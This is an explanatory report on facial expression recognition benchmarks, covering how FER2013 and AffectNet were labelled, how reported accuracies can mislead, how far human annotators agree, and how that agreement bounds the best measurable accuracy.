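# Benchmark and Field Accuracy in Facial Expression Recognition

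## What do the FER2013 and AffectNet accuracy figures measure?

Facial expression recognition assigns an image or video of a face to one of a fixed list of expression categories. The seven usual categories are neutral and the six basic emotions of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust). Some datasets add contempt as an eighth. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, defines the task by the expression displayed and treats the person's actual feelings as a separate problem.

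Researchers usually report accuracy on collections of photographs from the web, especially FER2013 and AffectNet. This benchmark accuracy is the share of a dataset's own test images for which the classifier gives the same label as the dataset. The better classifiers now score around 75% on FER2013 and 68% on AffectNet with seven categories. The usefulness of these figures depends on where the labels came from and which images the researchers used for testing.

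### From photograph to label

A face detector first draws a box around each face in the photograph. A second model then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The software uses these to rotate and scale the face to a standard position (alignment), then crops away the background and resizes the result, often to 224×224 pixels. Finally, a classifier, nearly always a neural network, turns the pixels into one score per category and outputs the category with the highest score.

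*OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes several free toolkits that chain these steps. OpenFace 3.0, for example, uses one network for detection, another for landmarks and a third, trained on AffectNet, for the expression. Some recent classifiers also use the landmarks again. *LaCoVL-FER* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) feeds them into the network alongside the image, so that the network gives more weight to the eyes, brows and mouth than to hair or background.

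Benchmark accuracy measures only the last of these steps. Both datasets consist of faces that a face detector found in image search results. A face that the detector missed, perhaps because it was dark or turned away, is not in the test images and cannot count as an error.

### How the makers of FER2013 labelled it

Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built FER2013 for a machine learning contest in 2013. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. Carrier and Courville combined 184 emotion keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to get nearly 600 queries for Google's image search. They kept the first 1,000 images for each query. Human labellers then rejected wrongly labelled images, corrected the cropping and removed some duplicates. The organisers shrank the remaining faces to 48×48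 grey pixels and mapped the keywords onto the seven categories.

The label is therefore a search term that survived a human check. Nobody looked at each face afresh and chose among seven options. (A later project did so with crowd workers and published the result as FER+.)

FER2013 contains 35,887 images, divided very unevenly among the emotion categories. There are 8,989 happy faces but only 547 disgusted ones (1.5% of the total). The standard split has 28,709 training images and two test sets of 3,589 each. During the contest, the organizers used one test set for the public leaderboard and kept the other private to determine the winner.

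### How the makers of AffectNet labelled it

Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected the images for *AffectNet* in much the same way but on a larger scale. They ran 1,250 queries in six languages on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and kept more than a million images in which software found a face and 66 landmarks. They hired and trained 12 annotators at the University of Denver, who labelled about 450,000 of the images by hand. For lack of time and money, only one annotator labelled each image, except for 36,000 that a second annotator labelled independently. The two agreed on 60.7% of those.

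The annotators did not see the search query, so their labels also show that the query is a poor guide to the expression. They labelled 48.9% of the images from happiness queries as happy. They labelled only 4% of the images from fear queries as fear, and 28.6% as happy. For disgust and contempt queries, 2.7% and 2.4% of images received the matching label. FER2013 used different queries and only one search engine, so these rates do not apply to it directly, but they suggest that its labels depend heavily on the labellers who rejected images.

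The annotators could also choose "none" (for expressions such as boredom or shame that fit no category), "uncertain" or "non-face". They assigned one of the eight expression categories to about 319,000 images and marked about 48,000 other faces, roughly 13% of all the faces, as "none" or "uncertain". Published accuracy figures exclude these faces, but a camera in use will also record faces like them.

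Mollahosseini and colleagues divided the labelled images into three parts:

- The test set consisted of the doubly annotated images. It kept the class mix of the web, with more than 11,000 happy faces and about 1,000 contemptuous ones. Where the two annotators disagreed, the makers preferred the label that matched the search query, and otherwise picked one at random.
- The validation set holds 500 images of each category, 4,000 in all for the eight expressions. The makers intended it for tuning, that is, for choosing settings such as the learning rate.
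- The training set took the rest.

The commonly used copy is smaller than the original. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that it has 291,651 images, already resized to 224×224 pixels. That total matches the 287,651 training and 4,000 validation images that other papers list.

This report also refers to three other datasets. RAF-DB contains about 30,000 web photographs with crowdsourced labels, and about half of the photographs are labeled with a single basic expression. ExpW contains 91,793 web images in seven expression categories. FER+ consists of the FER2013 images, each relabeled by several crowd workers.

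### Accuracy, recall and F1 on 100 images

Suppose a test set has 70 happy faces, 20 neutral ones and 10 fearful ones, and a classifier sorts them as shown in the table below, which is called a confusion matrix.

| True label | Predicted happy | Predicted neutral | Predicted fear | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy (70) | 63 | 7 | 0 | 90% |
| Neutral (20) | 4 | 15 | 1 | 75% |
| Fear (10) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30% |

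Accuracy is the number of correct answers on the diagonal divided by the number of images, which is (63 + 15 + 3) / 100, or 81%. Recall is the same calculation within one row. For fearful faces, it is 3 / 10, or 30%. Average recall gives rare and common categories equal weight, and here it is (90 + 75 + 30) / 3, or 65%. A program that always answered "happy" would have 70% accuracy but 33% average recall.

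Unlike recall, precision accounts for false alarms. The classifier called four faces fearful and three of them were, so its precision for fear is 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For fear it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 + 0.30), or about 0.43, and the average F1 score over the three categories is about 0.66.

If the test set had the same number of images in each category and the recalls did not change, accuracy would fall from 81% to 65% and would equal average recall. AffectNet's validation set does have the same number of images in each category, so accuracy and average recall are equal on it. *Exploiting Emotional Dependencies with Graph Convolutional Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) reports average recall on that set under the name "mean class accuracy", and this figure can be compared directly with plain accuracy on the same set.

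The effect is large. Mollahosseini and colleagues trained AlexNet in several ways, including a plain version that used the images in their natural proportions and a weighted version with heavier penalties for errors on rare categories. On the test set, which has many happy faces, the plain version scored 72% and the weighted version 64%. On the balanced validation set, the plain version scored 40% and the weighted version 58%. A commercial service from Microsoft scored 68% on the test set and 37% on the validation set.

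Class mix explains only part of the drop. When the researchers balanced the test set by discarding images at random, the plain network still scored 54%, 14 points higher than on the validation set. Some other difference between the two sets must explain the rest, possibly how the dataset's makers settled disagreements between annotators.

### FER2013 scores since 2013

Yichuan Tang won the 2013 contest with a neural network that correctly classified 71.2% of the private test images (2,554 of 3,589). The runner-up scored 69.3%. The best entry with hand-designed features scored 67.5%.

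These figures look less impressive beside the organisers' baseline. James Bergstra built networks in which only the final classifier was trained. The best single network scored 60% and a combination of several scored 65.5%, about the same as the 65% (give or take five points) that Goodfellow measured for people. Only four of the 56 teams beat the combination.

Progress since then has been slow. The highest accuracy among the methods that Georgiou and colleagues compare on the official test images is 74.09%, from 2019. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Facial Expression Recognition On Fer2013*, lists several higher figures: 75.42% for *Local Learning with Deep and Handcrafted Features for Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), 76.12% for EmoNeXt, 76.82% for a combination of seven networks, and 79.79% for ResEmoteNet. EmoNeXt's accuracy is about five points higher than the 2013 winner's.

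Newer systems do not always score higher on FER2013. *ExpressNet-MoE* (Banerjee, Gothwal and Biswas, 2025) reports 64.66% for a system that combines three feature extractors, which is less than Bergstra's untrained layers achieved.

These papers did not all use the same test images. Banerjee and colleagues and *FaceTopoNet* (2022) both tested on the two official test parts combined, a total of 7,178 images. *Facial Emotion Recognition on FER-2013 using an EfficientNetB2-Based Approach* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, leaving the official test part untouched and setting aside 12.5% of the training images for tuning.

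Some of the highest scores are not comparable with Tang's 71.2% because they come from a different procedure. Georgiou and colleagues point out that FLEPNet's 80.72% comes from tenfold cross-validation, in which its developers divided the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other nine. The network learned from more images than the official split allows and was tested on different ones. HyperAI also lists a score of 94.34%, almost 15 points above the next entry, for a network trained with extra data.

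### AffectNet scores with seven and eight categories

To interpret an AffectNet score, readers first need to know how many categories it covers. Many researchers drop contempt, which leaves 3,500 validation images instead of 4,000 and makes the task easier. The table shows some of the scores that Georgiou and colleagues collected from the original papers and checked against them, plus the score of the 2017 weighted AlexNet.

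| Method | Year | Seven categories | Eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, weighted | 2017 | – | 58% |
| SPWFA-SE | 2020 | 59.23% | – |
| VTFF | 2021 | – | 61.85% |
| EAC | 2022 | 65.32% | – |
| POSTER | 2023 | 67.31% | 63.34% |
| S2D | 2024 | 67.62% | 63.06% |
| POSTER++ | 2025 | 67.49% | 63.77% |
| QWTR | 2025 | 68.37% | – |
| MHAN | 2026 | 67.74% | 65.08% |

Where a method has both scores, the eight-category one is about three to five points lower. Comparing one paper's seven-category figure with another's eight-category figure can therefore suggest an advance where there is none. One odd result in the survey is BReG-NeXt (2020), which scored 68.50% on eight categories. This is higher than any seven-category score in the table, although the eight-category task is harder, and the survey lists no unusual test conditions that would explain it.

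Banerjee and colleagues report 74.77% for ExpressNet-MoE on seven categories and 72.55% on eight, which would put it more than six points ahead of everything in the table. But they tested it on their own split of AffectNet images, not on the official validation set. They selected 28,175 images and used 22,540 for training and 5,635 for testing. Their comparison table lists the results beside scores cited from other papers, and most of those scores come from the official validation images.

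Results on the other datasets make it likely that the split, rather than the network, produced the lead. On RAF-DB, where Banerjee and colleagues used 3,068 test images, ExpressNet-MoE scored 84.29%, while S2D and MHAN both reached 92.57%. On FER2013, it trails EmoNeXt by more than 11 points. An easier selection of images is the simpler explanation for the lead, although a network this far behind on two datasets could in principle be far ahead on a third.

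Other high scores need the same check. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison table lists a network by Uniyal and colleagues at 70% on eight categories, but their paper also says that Uniyal's group used a subset of AffectNet. The table lists ResEmoteNet at 72.93% on seven categories. Until someone runs these networks on the official validation images, 68% for seven categories and 65% for eight are safer figures for the state of the art.

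### Testing on the images meant for tuning

Even the official AffectNet scores are limited because they come from the validation set. The makers reserved the doubly annotated images for testing but seem never to have released them. According to *SAF-BAGE* (2018), the dataset's author withheld the test set and urged researchers to use the validation set. The 2021 paper on emotional dependencies gives the same reason for testing on validation images. In 2024, *AffectNet+*, by Fard, Hosseini and colleagues in the original makers' Denver group, still described the doubly annotated images as private. The group has since used most of them as training data for a new labelling method, so even if the images were released, they would no longer be a fresh test for systems that learn from the new labels.

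A neural network passes through its training images many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Accuracy on new images typically rises, levels off, and then fluctuates or declines as the network begins to memorise the training images. Researchers save the network after each epoch and keep the version that performs best on labelled images outside the training set. With AffectNet, they often report the final result on those same images.

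*Label quality in AffectNet* (Kim and Wallraven, 2021) shows how much accuracy can depend on which training epoch is reported. Kim and Wallraven trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 50 epochs on AffectNet with eight categories. It scored 49.72% on the validation set after the first epoch, 59.25% at its best epoch and 53.15% after the last. The 6.1-point difference between the best and last epochs was some three times the gap between the best epoch and the best published score at the time, which was about 61%.

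Some of the six points are real, because a network that has trained for too long is worse, and stopping earlier is sound practice. But picking the highest of 50 scores on one set of images also inflates the result through luck. If all 50 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.7 points on 4,000 images. Successive versions share most of their errors, so the actual inflation should be smaller. Researchers also use the same 4,000 images to choose learning rates, image sizes and network designs, and each choice adds a little more inflation.

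FER2013 had better protection against overfitting at first. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a completely new dataset because researchers overfit to benchmarks they use repeatedly, and contestants could not see their private scores until the end. That protection ended with the contest, and researchers have now used the same test images for 13 years.

Banerjee and colleagues also kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Their training and test images add up to the full number of images in both AffectNet and FER2013, leaving none for a separate validation set. They either took the validation images from the training set or chose the version using the test images.

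### How much of a new record is chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample of similar photographs would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The margin is ±1.5 points both for an accuracy of 71% on the 3,589 test images of FER2013 and for an accuracy of 65% on the 4,000 validation images of AffectNet.

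Successive records are usually closer together than that. Ranked by score on seven categories, POSTER, POSTER++, S2D, MHAN and QWTR are 0.18, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.63 points apart. On 3,500 images, these gaps amount to four to 22 photographs. EmoNeXt's lead of 0.7 points over the 2018 local-learning method on FER2013 would be 25 photographs out of 3,589.

The comparison slightly understates the evidence for each new record, because two classifiers tested on the same photographs share many of their errors, which makes the gap between their scores more certain than either score alone. If one is right and the other wrong on 15% of 3,500 images, the margin on the gap is about ±1.3 points. Most of the gains from one record to the next are still well within that margin, but the rise from 58% to 65% on eight categories between 2017 and 2026 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

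These margins cover only the uncertainty from random sampling of the test photographs. They leave out variation between training runs and are calculated as if every label were correct. More test images would narrow the margins but would not correct any wrong labels.

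## How far do people agree on which expression a face shows?

Two people who label the same web photograph from a short list of expressions agree between 60% and 75% of the time. Researchers measure agreement in two ways. They can ask people to guess a dataset's existing labels, which gives a human accuracy to compare with a classifier's, or they can have several people label the same images independently and count the matches, which gives an agreement rate.

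### Human accuracy on FER2013

The human accuracy of 65% on FER2013, give or take five points, comes from a small test by Ian Goodfellow, one of the organisers of the 2013 contest. People scored only 68%, with the same margin, when he tested them on 1,500 images of members of his laboratory acting out the seven expressions. Nobody could have mislabelled these images, because each label was the expression the person had set out to make. Labelling errors therefore probably don't explain most of the low score on FER2013, even though its labels began as search terms.

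People scored only three points higher on the acted faces than on FER2013, which is within the margin of error. If wrong labels were the main reason for their errors on FER2013, the difference should have been much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that label errors do not make the task significantly harder, at least for humans. Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement. The argument has a gap, which Goodfellow and colleagues partly acknowledge. Laboratory members are not actors, and badly acted fear is hard to recognise, so wrong labels in one set and bad acting in the other could produce similar scores.

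In *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV*, Albanie and Vedaldi (2016) asked people to label 500 random faces from FER2013's public test images and 383 film stills from SFEW 2.0, a dataset with the same seven categories. Each face received at least four answers, mostly from people outside computer vision. To keep the annotators motivated, Albanie and Vedaldi made the work a competition with a leaderboard and a running score. The score also gave annotators some chance to learn how the dataset's makers had used each category.

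Average accuracy was 58.2% on FER2013 and 53.0% on the film stills. Accuracy varied widely between annotators (by ±8.0 and ±9.4 points), so at least some reached Goodfellow's 65%. Albanie and Vedaldi suggest that the stills were harder because an image search for "enraged" returns fairly typical angry faces, whereas a film frame shows whatever the actor's face was doing at that moment.

### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

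Raw percentages are hard to compare across tasks. Two people who labelled every face "happy" or "neutral" by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both people used each category as often as they do now but ignored the faces. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

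In *Emotion Recognition Ability Test Using JACFEE Photos*, war veterans and their offspring looked at posed photographs and chose among seven emotions, with contempt in place of neutral. They picked the intended emotion 76.3% of the time. Almost a quarter of their answers were wrong, even though posed photographs are about as clear as the task gets. Each emotion came up equally often, so a person who ignored the photographs would be right one time in seven, even if they favored some answers over others. That makes p_e 0.143 and kappa (0.763 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143), or 0.72.

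Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Albanie and Vedaldi report 0.574 for FER2013 and 0.424 for the film stills. If their annotators used the categories about as often as the datasets do, two annotators would agree on roughly 65% of the FER2013 images and 52% of the film stills.

These estimates qualify Goodfellow's conclusion when compared with the accuracies. On the film stills, annotators agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with the dataset (52% and 53%). On FER2013, they agreed with one another more often than with the dataset (65% and 58%), so FER2013 seems to contain some labels that most people would reject. But correcting all of those labels would still leave most of the problem, because two annotators looking at the same face disagree about a third of the time.

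Albanie and Vedaldi's third test shows that people can also agree and be wrong. Annotators watched 250 short clips of contestants' faces from the game show *Deal or No Deal* and guessed whether each contestant had just received good or bad news. They were right 62% of the time. Their kappa was 0.491, which for a two-way choice means that, on average, two annotators agreed on about three-quarters of the clips.

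### Double annotation in AffectNet

The best-known agreement rate comes from AffectNet, where two annotators gave the same label to 60.7% of 36,000 images. They chose among eleven categories: eight expressions plus None, Uncertain and Non-Face. Readers often compare this rate with the scores of classifiers that choose among only seven or eight categories, which is a different task.

Of the three extra categories, Non-Face raises the agreement figure, while Uncertain and None lower it. When one annotator chose Non-Face, the other did so 83.9% of the time, since a watermark or a cartoon is easy to spot. The rate was 20.6% for Uncertain and 9.6% for None. Mollahosseini and colleagues looked at some of the None images and thought they showed very subtle emotions that are easily confused with other categories.

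The published percentages suggest that when both annotators placed a face in one of the eight expressions, they chose the same one roughly three-quarters of the time. This estimate is rough because the same percentages, weighted by category size, give an overall agreement rate of about 65% instead of the reported 60.7%. Kappa over all eleven categories is about 0.5, assuming the doubly annotated images had the same class mix as the rest.

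The annotators disagreed this much even after three training sessions on 200 images, with feedback, and a tutorial that defined every category.

### The 800 relabelled images

Kim and Wallraven had 13 people at Korea University relabel 800 AffectNet images, 100 from each of the eight categories. Of the 10,400 votes, 8,658 (83.25%) differed from the original label.

A trained annotator chose those 800 images by going quickly through each category and picking out faces that seemed "confusing", so the figure applies to the worst of AffectNet and is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The paper is also inconsistent. If 83.25% of votes differed from the original label, 16.75% matched it, but the discussion section gives that share as 13%.

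Either way, the first annotator's labels were almost no help in predicting which expressions 13 other people would see in these faces. Those labels were spread evenly over eight categories, so unrelated votes would still have matched them 12.5% of the time.

The votes still followed a pattern, moving heavily towards neutral and happy and away from contempt, fear, sadness and disgust. Kim and Wallraven compared participants' voting patterns with one another and found an average correlation of 0.55, which they call medium to good.

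### Valence and arousal

Instead of using categories, some researchers ask people to rate an expression's valence (how positive or negative it is) and arousal (where it falls between calm and excited or agitated). AffectNet's annotators clicked a point in a circle to give each a value between −1 and +1. Kim and Wallraven's participants rated each on a nine-point scale that used small cartoon figures. The table shows the correlations between annotators.

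| Faces | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, all doubly annotated faces | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| AffectNet, only faces that both annotators put in the same category | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Kim and Wallraven, 800 confusing faces | 0.87 | 0.47 |

People agree well about a face's valence, even when they disagree about which expression it shows. They agree much less about arousal, which Mollahosseini and colleagues think is more subjective, especially in a still image.

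The 0.95 in the second row overstates how closely annotators agreed. AffectNet's software had a permitted region for each category (for happy, a valence above 0 and an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5) and warned annotators who clicked outside it. They could override the warning, but it still steered two people who had both chosen "happy" to the same part of the circle. Kim and Wallraven set no such limits, so their 0.87 for valence is more convincing.

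In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should move from categories to continuous scales, because a single majority-vote label hides real ambiguity. Most of their evidence comes from recorded conversations. For still photographs, the figures above support their argument on valence but hardly on arousal, where Kim and Wallraven's participants were no more consistent than they were about categories.

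Huo and Ge (2025) ran into the same difficulty when they put FER2013 on such scales in *VAD-Net*. They had a trained team rate the images for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person seems), each in five steps. They kept about 18,260 of the 35,887 images. A few of the others contained no face, and the rest failed their consistency requirements. Losing about half of the dataset suggests that scales do not remove the problem, although the loss is not an agreement rate because it depends on how strict the requirements are. Huo and Ge found dominance the hardest of the three to annotate.

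### Experts and a list of 40 emotions

Even annotators with psychology degrees agreed little in *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four of these experts rated each of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, scoring 40 emotions per face from 0 (absent) to 7. The average weighted kappa between two experts was only 0.20, with each disagreement penalised by the square of the distance between their scores.

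The long list of emotions explains much of this. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ratings and found a kappa of 0.468 on the five emotions the experts rated most reliably, which included elation, anger and surprise. Kappa was 0.163 on the other 35. For one portrait, the four experts scored relief at 7, 0, 0 and 3.

Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when the category is rare. Suppose two experts each find fear in 10 of 100 faces and overlap on five of them. They agree on 90 faces (five with fear and 85 without), but they would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Hallmen and colleagues point out that even the five reliable emotions were present in only 13% to 28% of the ratings. A kappa calculated across 40 mostly absent emotions therefore isn't directly comparable to one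 from a choice among seven.

Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to ambiguous faces than to careless experts, because reliability varied widely between emotions. It was highest for elation and slightly below chance for interest, and carelessness would have lowered reliability for elation too. However, their data don't show whether the faces or the words were ambiguous, and "interest" may mean different things to different psychologists.

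### Why people disagree

Many faces show a mixture of expressions, or barely any expression at all. Bryant, Deng and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective*, measured how many by dropping the single choice. For each of 1,000 web images from ExpW, nine crowd workers rated all six basic emotions on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Bryant and colleagues counted an emotion as present if the median rating was at least moderate:

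| Emotions present at moderate strength or more | Share of faces |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7% |
| One | 58.5% |
| Two | 10.1% |
| Three or four | 2.7% |

A single label suits the 58.5% of images well. For the 28.7%, an annotator has to decide whether a faint smile is happy or neutral, and reasonable people can disagree. For the remaining 13%, any single label leaves out something that most observers saw. The shares would differ in another collection, since Bryant and colleagues chose sharp images and sampled them for a variety of expressions.

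They also checked how many annotators such ratings require. They fitted a curve to some of the nine ratings and tested how well it predicted the rest. The predictions improved quickly up to five or six annotators and only slowly after that. By comparison, most images in AffectNet have one annotator.

Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, compare giving a face a single emotion label to calling a cyan object either green or blue. They relabelled AffectNet automatically, turning each face's valence and arousal into a mixture of emotions, and checked the result against ratings from 22 people, who set a slider for each emotion on 126 images. The two sets of mixtures were similar when averaged over all the images, although the human ratings included more contempt and fear. The check was small, and similar averages can occur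 alongside large differences on individual faces.

A short list of options also raises agreement, because it supplies the words and lets people eliminate implausible answers. *The Meso-Expression Test* gives the example of a cackling face with the options amusement, anger, sadness and boredom, and notes that the list gives the answer away. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, participants agreed less when they named the expression in their own words than when they picked a face from an array, even after a correction for guessing. Agreement rates from a list of seven therefore understate agreement on blended faces and overstate how far people would spontaneously see the same expression.

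Annotators also lack context. A cropped photograph leaves out what happened a second earlier, what the person was saying and who else was there. Video restores some of this, but agreement is not much higher. For DFEW, a collection of film clips, ten trained annotators each chose one of seven expressions per clip. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) report in *When Models Disagree with the Majority* that in about a quarter of the 16,372 clips, no expression received at least six of the ten votes. Among the 11,697 test clips, all of which had such a majority, the vote was unanimous for 3,114, or 27%. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) found a similar share for the still images of FER+ in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, though the two datasets differ in their categories and number of votes.

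In video, an expression can also change during the clip. Kawamura, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation*, name this and the mixing of emotions as major sources of ambiguity. They had crowd workers re-annotate another video collection, FERV39k, and published the share of votes for each expression instead of a single label.

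Pandey and colleagues have evidence that many dissenting votes are not slips of attention. They ran Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes images and text, on the DFEW clips without training it on them. When the model was wrong on a clip where annotators had disagreed, it chose an emotion that at least one annotator had also chosen 61.7% of the time. Some matches would arise anyway, because people and models tend to confuse the same emotions. To estimate how many, they shuffled the wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and the same number of majority votes, and the rate fell to 43.1%. Even where nine annotators had outvoted one, the model's errors matched the lone dissenter 44.9% of the time, against 31.0% after shuffling. If dissenting votes were pure slips, shuffling would have made no difference, so something in those particular clips must have suggested the minority emotion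 to both the annotators and the model.

Annotators may also be influenced by which expressions they expect to be common. In Kim and Wallraven's study, participants saw an even mix of categories, but their votes matched the proportions in AffectNet as a whole much better (a correlation of 0.71). Kim and Wallraven suspect that people fall back on experience, in which most faces are neutral, many are happy and few show contempt. This would be a sensible strategy when a face is ambiguous. But the images were chosen for being confusing, and many of them may simply have looked neutral. The results are consistent with both explanations.

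The evidence on culture is the most limited. *Beyond Universality* (2026) describes separate sets of videos of South Asian and African faces, which four trained annotators labeled with one of seven expressions under a psychologist's supervision. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.70 for the South Asian clips and 0.64 for the African ones. The gap could come just as easily from the choice of clips as from the annotators' familiarity with the faces. Kim and Wallraven's participants in Seoul disagreed with labels made in Denver, but they were also untrained and saw images chosen for difficulty. To measure the effect of culture, researchers would need groups from different countries to label the same random sample of photographs under the same instructions, and none of these studies did that.

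## How does disagreement between annotators limit measurable accuracy?

A classifier outputs one category for each face. If annotators would give that face different labels, no single output can match all of them, so even the best possible classifier loses points on a benchmark. The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected score that any classifier could reach against a given set of labels if it sees only the image. AffectNet's ceiling is higher than 60.7%, the rate at which its two annotators agreed, although people often quote that figure as the ceiling. The ceiling depends on how the annotators' votes are spread and how the dataset's creators turned those votes into one label.

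### The ceiling for one face

Suppose ten annotators label a face, and six choose neutral and four choose sad. If a large pool of annotators would split the same way, two people chosen at random from it would both say neutral with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say sad with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they would agree 52% of the time.

If 60% of annotators label a face "neutral" and 40% label it "sad", a classifier can match a randomly chosen annotator at most 60% of the time, by always answering "neutral". Always answering "sad" would match 40% of the time, and alternating between the two would give a rate in between.

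In general, if a share p_k of annotators gives an image label k:

- two annotators agree with probability Σp_k², the sum of the squared shares
- the best guess matches one annotator with probability max p_k, the largest share

The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. If the dataset's makers publish the majority label of these ten votes, "neutral" is always correct and the ceiling for this face is 100%. With so few voters, however, the majority label still depends partly on chance. If ten new people from the same pool voted on the face, "neutral" would win 63% of the time, tie with "sad" 20% of the time and lose 17% of the time.

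### From one face to a dataset

Researchers seldom know the shares for each image, but they often know the agreement rate *A* over the whole dataset, which is enough to bound the ceiling *C* on accuracy measured against a single annotator's labels.

Take one face and call its largest share *m*. No share exceeds *m*, so Σp_k² is at most *m* × Σp_k, which is just *m* because the shares add up to 1. The sum also contains the term *m*² and nothing negative, so it is at least *m*². For every face, then:

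m² ≤ Σp_k² ≤ m

Now average over all the faces. The average of Σp_k² is *A* and the average of *m* is *C*, so the right-hand side gives *A* ≤ *C*. The left-hand side says that the average of *m*² is at most *A*. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so *C*² ≤ *A* as well. Together:

A ≤ C ≤ √A

An agreement rate of 60.7% is therefore consistent with an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 60.7% to 77.9%. The table shows three patterns of disagreement that produce the same agreement rate.

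| How annotators disagree | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 21% of faces, evenly split between two labels on the rest | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Split 73 to 27 between two labels on every face | 60.7% | 73.1% |
| One favourite on every face, other votes spread evenly over ten more labels | 60.7% | 77.6% |

The agreement rate equals the accuracy ceiling only in the first pattern, where annotators split evenly on every disputed face. In real disputes, one label is usually more common, so a classifier can score above the agreement rate by always choosing that label.

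The proof makes three assumptions. Annotators must work independently, without seeing each other's answers. They must be interchangeable, meaning that each has the same probability of choosing a given label for a given face. The test labels must come from the same process as the labels used to measure agreement. Facial expression datasets violate the last two assumptions fairly often.

### Is agreement an upper limit?

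Language researchers have debated longest whether agreement between annotators limits measurable accuracy. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that say it is the upper limit for a program. None of the six cites a source for the claim, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one. The search found 20 systems, from six papers, that had scored above the agreement of their annotators. These 20 cases are hard to dismiss, although most compare a system's F1 score with an agreement measure, and the two are only loosely comparable.

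Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reproduced the effect in a simulation. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes, choosing at random with a probability that depended on the item. A simple logistic regression model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators reached an average F1 score of 0.58 against each other, and the model reached 0.67 against them. By the inequality above, the model scores higher because it always gives the more likely label, while an annotator sometimes gives the less likely one.

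The model's performance fell below the annotators' level of agreement when Richie and colleagues hid an important enough piece of the information the annotators had used. A weak network, or one given faces at too low a resolution, can fall below that level for a similar reason.

Agreement between annotators roughly predicts a classifier's performance but does not limit it. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesizes that agreement approximates an upper bound for classifiers. On Albanian and Spanish tweets, its classifier did barely better than chance and came very close to the annotators' agreement. But Boguslav and Cohen found that some systems beat their annotators, and even among those systems, agreement and performance had a rank correlation of 0.81.

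The square root of the agreement rate, √A, can also be read as a limit on the annotators' own accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that every item has a true label nobody can observe. Two annotators who are both right must agree. If one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, the agreement rate is at least the product of their accuracies. Average accuracy therefore can't exceed √A, apart from a small correction when there are few annotators. On this reasoning, AffectNet's annotators were right about at most 77.9% of the images on average, whatever the true labels were.

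Xu and colleagues argue that a model scoring above √A against combined human labels is more accurate than the average annotator, and they found language models that did so. Their argument also assumes that where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. A network trained on labels from the same kind of annotators could easily learn their shared mistakes. For faces, researchers would also have to decide whether the true label is observers' judgement or the person's own report.

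### Estimating the ceiling from many votes

When each image has many labels, researchers can estimate the highest possible accuracy directly, instead of bounding it, by averaging the share of annotators who chose each image's most common label. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) did this for tasks with two categories, where the lowest possible error is the average share who chose the less common label. They tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using labels from about 50 people for each test image.

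A strong network had an error rate below the estimated minimum. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that it had overfitted to the test images, so they tested it on a version of the test set without copies of training images and then on newly collected photographs. Its error rate rose but stayed below the estimated minimum.

The labels were the more likely cause. The original CIFAR-10 labels began as search terms, which people then checked. The 50 annotators had to choose among ten classes from a 32×32-pixel picture, and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from these annotators' votes, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum.

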